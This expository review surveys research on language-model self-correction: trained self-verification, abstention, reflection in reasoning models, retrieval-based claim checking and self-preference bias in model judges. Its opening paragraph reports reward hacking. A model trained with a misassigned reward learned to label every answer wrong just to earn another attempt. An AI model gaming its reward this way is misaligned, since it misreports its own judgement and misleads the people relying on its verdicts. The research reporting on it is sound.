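Jiang and colleagues propose PAG, in which the same model answers, judges its answer, and writes another only if it judges that answer wrong. SCoRe has no such judging step. PAG's training rewards right answers and right verdicts separately. When the researchers let the reward for a later answer count towards the verdict before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict always gave it another try.

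After PAG training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 62.2% on its first answer to 65.2% on its last, slightly above the two competing methods. Its accuracy at judging its own answers improved much more, from 30.3% before training to 81.7% after. The trained model recognised 91.2% of its right answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones. The 30.3% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the untrained model probably often failed to give a readable verdict, and some of the improvement is in format. But 81.7% is well above the 62% that the model would score by calling every answer right.

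The trained model was better at spotting errors than at fixing them. Out of 100 problems, it correctly flagged about 25 wrong answers and needlessly flagged about five right ones, but revising all 30 produced a net gain of only three right answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*) went further and rewarded models only for judging their own solutions, not for solving problems. The table compares this with ordinary training on answers and with alternating between the two. It gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems and, where reported, average solution length in tokens.

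| Model | Trained to answer | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models trained to judge solutions answered roughly as accurately as models trained to answer, and their solutions were much shorter. A plausible reason is that a model can't judge a maths solution well without working through the problem. The researchers also argue that training a model to answer does not make it better at judging. Their evidence for this is strong for the two smaller models. However, when the 7-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions, training it to answer improved its accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points gained from training it to judge.

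Abbasloo and Cheng trained models to withstand counterarguments. The model answers a question, writes the strongest argument it can against its own answer, judges that argument, and answers again. Training rewards correct answers and correct judgments, and penalizes the model for abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a valid correction.

The test used Qwen3-8B's first answers, with Gemini-3.8-flash arguing against each one. When the first answer was right and the challenge wrong, the untrained model kept its answer 30.6% of the time, a model trained with SCoRe 26.9%, and the paper's own model 78.0%. When the challenge was right, the three models accepted it 97.0%, 98.4% and 73.4% of the time, respectively. The paper's model therefore misses more valid corrections, but its average of the two rates is about 12 points higher than the untrained model's and 13 points higher than the SCoRe model's.

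This training protects a model from bad arguments, including its own, but leaves its final answers only slightly more accurate than its first ones. When Gemma-2 9B argued against itself on nine test sets, its average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 19.9% without the training and rose from 36.9% to 37.8% with it.

All these methods build on abilities the model already has. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then showed them their own wrong solutions to maths problems. The training produced no real self-correction in Korean.

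### Learning to decline

A model that can spot errors it cannot fix could decline to answer. If the model trained with PAG had declined whenever it flagged an error, it would have given about 57 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 30 refusals per 100 problems. With revision, it gave 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

VeriFY, from Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trains models to decline in this way on factual questions. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model wrongly answers Jane Austen. The researchers build a training example as follows:

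1. They record the model's first answer, Jane Austen.
2. A stronger model writes a check question that approaches the same fact from another side, such as whether the novel appeared before or after Austen's death.
3. The original model answers the check question without seeing its first answer. It replies that the novel appeared long after.
4. The model answers the original question again with the check in view, and now names George Eliot.
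5. A judge model compares the two answers. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If they disagree, it ends with a refusal.

The example therefore ends in a refusal even though the second answer is right. The researchers keep an example only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or if the first was wrong and the two disagreed. To avoid teaching the model that Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, they leave the false answer in the text for the model to read but do not train the model to reproduce it. The fine-tuned model writes the whole check itself before it answers or declines.

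The table shows TriviaQA results for the four larger Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The results are for the version of the method that ignores everything up to the last false statement in each example. The last column gives the share of all questions that the model used to answer correctly and now declines.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
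| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 7.7% |

In the eight models tested, the number of wrong answers fell by 34% to 76%. The paper's abstract gives 9.7–53.3%, which does not match its detailed results. The share of right answers also fell in every model, by 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points. The models still answered 85% to 94% of answerable questions, a measure the paper calls recall. The refusals alone would have reduced right answers by more than this, so each model must also have gained between one and five percentage points of new right answers. Some of these may be real corrections, but fine-tuning on trivia questions could also have produced them.

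VeriFY lowers every model's plain accuracy. Whether it makes them more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With VeriFY, Gemma-2-9B's right answers fall by 2.3 percentage points and its wrong answers by 12.0. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, its overall score improves when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.19 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, which made fewer errors to begin with, the penalty has to be more than 0.80.

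A simpler method that needs no training came close to VeriFY for some models. The model declines to answer when several sampled answers disagree, which means it must generate several answers to every question. With this method, Gemma-2-9B gave 74.0% right answers and 11.3% wrong ones. But Gemma-3-12B gave 13.7% wrong answers, nearly twice as many as with VeriFY.

Each model also has to be trained on its own mistakes. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples built from Qwen2.5-7B's answers, it declined only 1.5% of questions. The examples reflected gaps in Qwen's knowledge, which are little help in identifying the gaps in Gemma's.

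### Revision before the answer appears

Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer, and developers train many of them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The written reasoning often contains phrases such as "wait, let me check that". The model drafts and revises in a single reply, and the user may see only the end of it.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this revision achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every place where the working reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such place as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up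 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A gain of a few points can remove a sizeable share of a model's errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, although the program that stopped it may sometimes have acted too early.

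Training experiments by Kang and colleagues agree with the SCoRe results on maths. In two models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the first possible answer rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3 and 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on sets of worked solutions. The share of solutions in which at least one reflection corrected a mistake ranged from 0% to 100%, but it made no difference to how often the models corrected their own mistakes.

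This way of counting misses corrections that a model makes before giving its first answer. If a model makes a mistake in its working, notices it and then reaches the right result, the study records a correct first answer. Reinforcement learning may well have taught models to catch more of these mistakes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the working. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles and had GPT-4o label more than a million solutions. A change of approach occurred in about 6.3% of them, became no more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. That need not mean the changes did harm, since a model is more likely to change course on a problem it finds hard. When the researchers instead forced a model to reconsider at times of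 high uncertainty, they report a gain of 8.4 points on 500 maths problems. Some of that may come simply from having another try.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual problems. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) repeatedly interrupted a model with the word "Wait" and sampled 20 answers after each round. On some problems, none of the answers were correct at first, but nearly all were within a few rounds. On others, the share of correct answers fell or stayed the same.

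#### What is left for a separate revision

A later revision step starts from an answer the model has already checked. Suppose the first answer a model considers is right 80% of the time, and reflection corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones, raising accuracy to 83.2%. A separate revision with the same rates would add another 2.5 points. But reflection has already failed to fix most of the remaining errors, so they are probably harder to correct. If the revision corrects only 5% of them and still spoils 1% of the right answers, it adds almost nothing.

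Results on real models are mixed. Zhang found that a separate revision raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, by 6.5 points on GSM8K. It corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong. The model's initial accuracy was 79.5%, which is low for school maths, so some of its first answers may have been cut off at the length limit, as Phi-4-reasoning-plus's were. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds of correction on two Qwen3 models across six test sets. The first round brought most of the improvement. When the system accepted a new answer only if it scored better than the old one, further rounds added nothing.

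## How does checking an answer against retrieved evidence work?

Training can teach a model to judge its own answers, but the model needs an outside source for facts it never learned. Retrieval-augmented verification can supply these facts by checking the draft answer against retrieved documents, usually one claim at a time. It can also replace a true statement with a false one if the search returns the wrong page or the checker misinterprets a relevant one.

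### One biography, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks about Elna Torvik, an invented engineer, and the model drafts this answer: "Elna Torvik, born in 1921, designed the Skarvik lift bridge. It opened in 1954, when she was 33, and won her a national prize." A typical system would check it as follows:

1. It splits the draft into claims, short statements that are each true or false on their own. "It" and "she" become "the Skarvik lift bridge" and "Elna Torvik".
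2. It writes a search query for each claim.
3. A search engine returns pages, and the system keeps the passage that best fits each query.
4. A checker, usually a language model, decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
5. An editor, often the same model with another instruction, changes the claims that failed.
6. The system checks the edited text again.

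| Claim | Search query | Evidence found | Verdict | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torvik was born in 1921 | When was Elna Torvik born? | Born in 1921 | Supported | None |
| Torvik designed the bridge | Who designed the Skarvik lift bridge? | Torvik, in a list of her works | Supported | None |
| The bridge opened in 1954 | When did the Skarvik lift bridge open? | Opened in 1957 | Contradicted | Change to 1957 |
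| Torvik was 33 at the time | How old was Torvik when the bridge opened? | Nothing about her age | Not mentioned | None yet |
| The bridge won Torvik a national prize | What prizes did Elna Torvik win? | Nothing about prizes | Not mentioned | Delete, keep or mark as unconfirmed |

After the first round of edits, the answer has the bridge opening in 1957 but still has Torvik aged 33, although someone born in 1921 would have been about 36. A second check can catch this mismatch. The claim about the prize is harder to check, because it may be true but missing from the pages the search found.

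*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system much like this for text from any model. The system writes questions about the draft instead of splitting it into claims, searches Google for each question and keeps the best four-sentence snippet. It then goes through the snippets one at a time and edits the draft only where a snippet conflicts with it. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, wrote the questions, judged whether snippets conflicted with the draft and made the edits.

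### What can go wrong at each step

When an answer is split into claims poorly, a true fact can end up in the same claim as a false one. The rule-based splitter in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) treated "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim. The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while an editor that rewrote it kept the prison term.

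The wording of a query affects whether the search finds evidence for or against a claim. One draft in the RARR tests included the claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the draft's own sentence found an article that supported it. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. Using the whole draft as one query raised an automatic measure of support by only 1.8 points, compared with 9.3 points when the system searched with separate questions.

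Even a good query may find nothing useful. RARR's search did best on distinct people, films and events, and worst on general statements such as "Video games require electricity", which few web pages state.

A checker can miss unsupported claims or raise false alarms, and the false alarms are easy to underestimate. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with human annotations of 6,921 claims. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the others. Because unsupported claims were a minority, the false alarms (1,549) outnumbered the correct flags (1,035).

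Checkers can also mistake related evidence for a contradiction. In one RARR example, the draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and the system changed NBC to MeTV.

An edit can claim more than the evidence supports. When Gao and colleagues removed RARR's agreement check, so that every snippet led to an edit, the system changed a claim about how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef. It replaced ocean currents with ships' ballast water because a snippet described ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general. RARR limits such errors by rejecting any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text.

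RARR does not recheck the revised answer, and some of its corrections were incomplete. In one draft, Homer Simpson had five fingers and therefore needed only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but kept the conclusion. Two newer systems check and revise in a loop. *RH-RAG* (2026) turns failed claims into new search queries and revises only the sentences that contain them. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole procedure until enough claims have support, and keeps a revision only if it raises the share of supported claims.

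### How often to search, and when

RARR searches many times after the draft is complete. Later systems changed the number and timing of the searches. Most of the tests below used models from 2022 and 2023, so the gains are weak evidence of how much current models would improve, but the differences between the designs are still informative.

#### Repeated criticism with a search engine

In CRITIC (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model answers a question, writes a search query, reads up to 400 characters from the top web page, and writes a criticism of its answer. It then answers again, for at most three rounds. Gou and colleagues also tested a version without the search engine, in which the model wrote the "evidence" from memory. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that accepts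 several answers to ambiguous questions.

| Test set | First answer | Criticism from memory | Criticism with search | Vote over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% | 52.6% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% | 35.8% |

Search accounted for most of the gain on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, however, voting over ten answers did just as well without documents.

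CRITIC also changed many answers that were already right. When the researchers used the answer key to correct only wrong answers, accuracy on AmbigNQ rose by 17.8 points to 69.6%. Without the answer key, CRITIC lost 7.6 of those points by changing right answers. The instruction may be partly responsible, because its wording ("What's the problem with the above answer?") implies a mistake, as did the wording that lowered accuracy in the self-correction tests.

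#### Checking each sentence before writing the next

An early mistake can lead to others. A model that gives Torvik the wrong profession in its first sentence will probably invent a career to match. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) therefore checks each sentence before the model writes the next. The model picks out details such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It then uses search results to label each detail true, false or lacking enough information. The system corrects false details and rewrites any sentence with an unconfirmed one. If it still can't confirm the detail, it adds the warning "not sure".

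The test used 183 biographies and a measure called FActScore, the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 71.8% to 94.5% with EVER. When the model answered the check questions from memory, the score reached only 75.2%. When the model had search results while writing its drafts, EVER raised the score from 92.7% to 95.8%.

#### One search and one correction

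To save time, *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) searches once, using the user's question, and reuses the results for every claim in the draft answer. If the model wrote the draft from memory, RAC tries to correct every claim. If the model used RAG, RAC first labels each claim true, false or not mentioned, and corrects only the false ones. It then rewrites the draft to match the corrected claims.

If the system searches with the question alone, it cannot use the draft to refine the search. This matters little for a biography, because the question already names the person. It would probably matter more for a multi-step question.

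Li and Flanigan ran the earlier methods with the same model (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and the same documents as RAC. The table gives FActScore on biographies.

| Correction method | Drafts from memory | Drafts written with RAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 93.4% |
| RARR | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| CRITIC | 85.2% | 92.0% |
| EVER (applied after the draft) | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| RAC | 88.2% | 93.7% |

With the best correction method, drafts written without retrieval scored about the same as uncorrected drafts written with RAG. Correcting the RAG drafts helped little at best, and two of the four methods made them worse. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older systems, which Li and Flanigan ran themselves. RARR, for instance, tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and FActScore counts those as errors.

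Whether to check claims before correcting them depends on the quality of the draft. When Llama-2-7B was used for every step, correcting every claim in RAG drafts lowered the score from 90.2% to 81.4%, while correcting only the claims that failed a check raised it slightly, to 90.7%. For drafts written without retrieval, correcting every claim raised the score from 48.7% to 79.8%, but checking first raised it only to 50.4%, evidently because the weak model missed most of its own errors.

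*EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same person or thing so that one search can cover the whole group. It skips the search if the model is highly confident of every claim in the group, which is safe only if that confidence is justified.

### Finding the step that failed

A RAG system that has retrieved the wrong passage needs another passage, while one that has misused the right passage needs another answer. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, trained a small model to tell these two failures apart. Their system, KALMV, reads the question, the passage and the answer, and gives one of three verdicts:

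- the passage does not help to answer the question, so the system fetches the next-best passage;
- the passage helps but the answer does not reflect it, so the model answers again;
- neither problem is present, so the user receives the answer.

A program labelled the training data using a simple rule. If a passage did not contain the reference answer, the program labelled the case a retrieval error. If the passage contained the reference answer but shared no words with the model's answer, the program labelled it a generation error. The rule is easy to apply but crude, since a passage can contain the right name by coincidence. Even so, the trained verifier, which has 250 million parameters, was right 78% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 66% for ChatGPT in the same role. Retrieval errors were the most common.

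With the smallest answering model, KALMV raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.3% to 50.4%. But KALMV withholds any answer that still fails after the last attempt, so its accuracy covers only the answers it gives, while the plain RAG system answers every question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 153 right. A verifier that passes 240 of those answers, 120 of them right, would raise accuracy to 50% without correcting any, and the user would receive 33 fewer right answers. Some of KALMV's gain comes from second attempts, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy figure.

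A checker may also do better with short facts than with whole passages. In *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model first reduces the retrieved text to short statements relevant to the question, called premises. It drafts an answer from the premises, scores how well they support the draft from 0 to 1, and revises the draft if the score is below a threshold. For Torvik's bridge, one premise would be "The Skarvik lift bridge opened in 1957", and a draft that gives the year as 1954 should score near zero.

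The PAVE team tested GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. On PubMedQA, which has medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.3%. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, it rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. Scoring support without first extracting premises added only about one point on each set.

The large gain on SQuAD may be due more to the form of the answers than to their accuracy. In a sample of 100 questions, the median answer shrank from 71 tokens with scoring alone to two with PAVE, the same length as the median reference answer. A 71-token answer can contain the right phrase and still fail a test that expects only the phrase. PubMedQA has fixed answer choices, so the form of an answer is less likely to affect its score, and the gain there was far smaller.

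### Support can rise while content disappears

The easiest way to make a text agree with its sources is to say less, so Gao and colleagues measured preservation as well as attribution. Attribution is the share of sentences that human readers judged fully supported by the attached evidence. Preservation depends on whether the revision kept the draft's intent and on how many characters it changed. They compared RARR with EFEC, an older editor trained on single sentences, and gave both the same evidence for 150 drafts of each kind.

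| Drafts | EFEC: attribution | EFEC: intent fully kept | RARR: attribution | RARR: intent fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Natural Questions | +12.9 points | 16.0% | +8.0 points | 90.0% |
| Reasoning chains | +27.2 points | 6.0% | +7.0 points | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | +35.5 points | 39.7% | +15.1 points | 95.6% |

One draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said that the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR changed only the report year, correcting it to 2015. EFEC cut the text to one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. That sentence was fully supported by the evidence, but it left out the head's name and the report year, which the reader might have wanted.

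Because RARR edits cautiously, it raised the share of sentences in the Natural Questions drafts that the evidence fully supported only from 35.4% to 43.4%. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of these drafts by hand and reached full support with a preservation score of 88%, so supporting the text with evidence and preserving the original draft need not conflict as sharply as they do in either system.

#### How deletion raises a precision score

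Most tests of long answers report factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

If the evidence supports six of a draft's ten claims, the draft's precision is 60%. Deleting the other four raises it to 100%, although the reader learns nothing new. Keeping only one supported claim also gives 100%. FActScore measures this kind of precision, so a high score after correction does not show that the system replaced any false claims with true ones.

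Some studies add a recall term, the number of supported claims divided by a target number K and capped at 1, and then combine the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If K is 10, the original draft scores 0.60. Deleting the four unsupported claims gives 0.75, correcting all four gives 1, and keeping only one supported claim gives 0.18. The measure therefore penalises deleting almost everything but still rewards deleting only the unsupported claims.

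Mulakkayala and colleagues tested the trade-off on 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported statements. They compared deleting each failed claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. If the replacement or rewrite failed a check, the system fell back on a simpler action. The table gives the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B, one of three judge models.

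| Action on failed claims | Answers judged to contain unsupported content | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 100% |
| Delete | 65.3% | 64% |
| Replace with source text | 69.1% | 75% |
| Rewrite | 70.5% | 80% |

The actions ranked in this order under all three judges, but the size of the effect varied. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 points under one judge and by 4 under another. The Llama judge had also flagged 78% of the answers that human annotators considered clean, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

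The amount of text kept also doesn't measure quality. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a supported sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming", which left the text about as long but without its point. The false alarms described earlier also did damage, as the system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that annotators had marked as clean.

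A system can also make a claim less specific instead of deleting it or keeping it unchanged. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) explores this option using the model's own confidence. "Opened in 1954" could become "opened in the 1950s", which is true whether the year was 1954 or 1957 and still tells the reader roughly when the bridge opened.

Removing an error is also easier than finding the right answer. In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo detect and revise false answers without any documents. Revision reduced the number of hallucinated answers by 72.5%, as counted by a judge model, but only 25.5% of the revisions were close enough to the reference answer to count as successful.

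#### What human readers found

In a small study of FactCorrector, people examined 30 answers that the system had corrected. Before correction, the answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. The system corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims. It preserved 60.9% of the right ones and failed to preserve 27.7%, and the rest were only partly preserved or impossible to rate. So an average answer gained about 1.6 corrected claims and lost about 1.2 right ones, though the system may have dropped some of the lost claims rather than made them false.

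At these rates, correction gains as many right claims as it loses when about 71% of the draft's claims are right. In the study's drafts, 66% were right, just below that point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw smaller gains on better drafts when they tested answers to history questions, in which at least 89% of the claims typically had support. CRITIC lowered precision with all four models they tested. RAC lowered it with two and raised it with two, although the paper's text reports losses for every rival method. FactCorrector's own scores never fell, but a fall was nearly impossible because the same kind of assessor decides which revisions to keep and then scores the result.

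### Missing, stale and wrong documents

A system needs a default for claims that the evidence doesn't mention. RAC keeps them, because deleting them gave worse results in early trials. EVER rewrites the sentence and warns the reader if doubt remains, while EAVer counts the claim as unsupported. The best choice depends on how complete the documents are. If a search of an official list of prizewinners doesn't find Torvik, she probably didn't win, but the lack of any mention of a prize in two short web pages is only weak evidence against it.

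An outdated document can do more harm than a missing one. For example, a system that found only the older peach article would have confirmed the draft's mistake about California. Favouring recent sources in the search will help with facts that change, but the most recent page is not always the relevant one, as in the MeTV error.

Several documents can outweigh one bad one, provided they are independent. Huang points out that several retrieved documents may derive from a single article. FactCorrector compares documents with one another as well as with the draft. It builds a network in which each link records the probability that a passage supports or contradicts a claim or another passage. It then uses the whole network to calculate how likely each claim is to be true, giving more initial weight to passages from sources it rates as reliable.

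This helps only up to a point, because correctors still change the meaning of some true claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the correctors 100 true claims, each with documents both for and against it, so the right response was to change nothing. By a judge model's ratings, RAC preserved the meaning of 73% to 87% of the claims, FactCorrector 60% to 87%, and CRITIC only 20% to 41%, depending on the language model each was paired with.

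#### When the evidence is ideal

Better documents alone may not be enough to correct a poor draft. Li and Flanigan replaced the search results with the biography test's own reference material, which removes retrieval errors. The scores are again for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Method | Ordinary search | Ideal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RAC on drafts from memory | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| RAG alone | 93.4% | 97.6% |
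| RAG, then RAC | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Ideal evidence barely improved the correction of drafts written from memory, so the documents were not the main obstacle. Such drafts probably contain many claims that even a perfect reference page neither confirms nor contradicts, and correction tends to leave them in. A model that is given the page before it writes is less likely to include them. The ideal documents also seem to be the same material used for scoring, so a model will score well just by staying close to the page. In ordinary use, no one can guarantee that the page is complete and correct.

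### Error rates with and without search

The FactCorrector experiments, from January 2026, compared correction with and without documents. The drafts were 200 explanations of everyday topics, taken from a collection that is half popular Reddit answers and half answers a language model wrote with deliberate errors. The table gives the share of claims that lacked support.

| Model | Draft | Corrected from memory | Search on the question only | RAC | FactCorrector |
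|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30% | 9% | 9% | 14% | 7% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 26% | 6% | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 28% | 21% | 15% | 16% |

In each row, the same model corrected the drafts and scored them. The drafts were identical in every row, but their measured error rate ranged from 22% to 38% depending on which model scored them. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

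Three of the four models corrected errors about as well from memory as with search. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit discussions in training. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally.

Biographies gave a very different result, at least for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. When it corrected ChatGPT's biographies from memory, their precision fell by about a quarter, probably because the model lacked many of the personal details. With RAC, precision rose by about two-thirds.

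These comparisons measure how much access to evidence helps in general, not how much it helps to fetch the evidence after the draft. On the biographies, a single search on the question, followed by a rewrite based only on the results, did almost as well as RAC's claim-by-claim correction. The amount of evidence also matters. In the GPT-4 test on recent events from Huang's review, increasing the number of search results in the prompt from one to five raised strict accuracy by 9.2 points, while increasing it from ten to fifteen raised it by 2.0.

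## How far does each approach depend on the model's own judgement?

Retrieved documents can supply facts that a model lacks, but the model still has to choose what to search for, interpret the passages and judge whether they are reliable. Query rewriting and self-correction depend on the model's judgement at other points.

| Decision | Query rewriting | Self-correction | Checking against documents |
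|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user mean? | The rewriter guesses | The draft's reading usually stands | The draft's reading usually stands |
| Is the draft wrong? | There is no draft yet | The model decides | The model decides claim by claim |
| Which claims need checking? | There are none yet | The model decides | The model splits up the draft and writes the searches |
| Does a passage support the claim? | Does not arise | Does not arise | The model decides |
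| Which source is right? | Arises only if a search follows | Memory is the only source | The model or a fixed rule decides |

An operator can take some of these decisions away from the model. The user can say what a question meant, a program can check a sum, and a fixed rule can rank an official register above a blog. Otherwise, the model that wrote the draft often makes all of these decisions.

Retrieved passages provide evidence independent of the model, whereas several answers from one model may repeat the same memorised error, as Huang points out. But an answer can still be wrong because the search was poor, the model relied on an unreliable source, or it failed to use a good passage. Huang's review describes ways to distinguish these causes. If a tester supplies a verified passage and the answer is still wrong, a better search will not help. Supplying a plausible false passage instead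 tests whether the model accepts false information, and moving a good passage within the prompt tests whether it overlooks text in some positions.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction could fail because models can't find their mistakes or because they can't fix them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. The study collected 2,186 of PaLM 2's step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four of the tasks, and a program marked it in the other. In one sorting problem, the fourth step omitted the word "hypochlorite" from the list, although the final answer included it.

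GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of the solutions. The human annotators had no special expertise and almost always agreed with one another. Asking a model about each step separately caught more mistakes but also raised more false alarms in solutions without mistakes.

To test repair, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The model kept the earlier steps, wrote a different version of the faulty one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Right answers were at risk because some, like the sorting example, contained a harmless mistake. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong, so knowing the location helped more than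 just trying again.

Even when told where the error was, PaLM 2 left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. Repair worked best on the swapped-objects puzzle, but the rates imply that even there it would lower accuracy if more than about 87% of answers were already right. That figure is rough because the test included only 45 right answers to this puzzle.

These models date from 2023, but later models have had the same difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given a correct solution.

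Jiang and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since their trained model flagged most of its wrong answers but repaired few of them. However, that model had only to judge whether an answer was wrong, and then had to start again without knowing where the error was. Knowing where the error is helps more than knowing only that there is one, because it tells the model which steps to keep. Checking each claim in a draft against documents locates the error and, if the search succeeds, also provides the correct fact.

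### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model may also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. Some errors were trivial, such as stating that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

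On average, 14 open-weight models that were not reasoning models corrected errors in their own replies 64.5% less often than errors in users' messages. This relative gap is called the blind spot. For example, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most cases where a model had missed its own error, it was able to produce the right answer.

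Models correct planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they make themselves, because they often know the right answer when an error is planted. Even when Tsui presented models' natural errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models acting as judges rated their own texts above others that people considered equally good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers, where a preference can be checked. Better problem-solvers were generally better judges, and when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on competition maths and 73% on MMLU. Writing out reasoning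 before the verdict reduced this tendency, and long reasoning reduced it most.

A model that prefers its own wrong answer when judging has probably misunderstood the question, and would find the same answer convincing whoever wrote it. This explanation is simpler than favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges preferred these answers nearly as often as their own. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after accounting for this.

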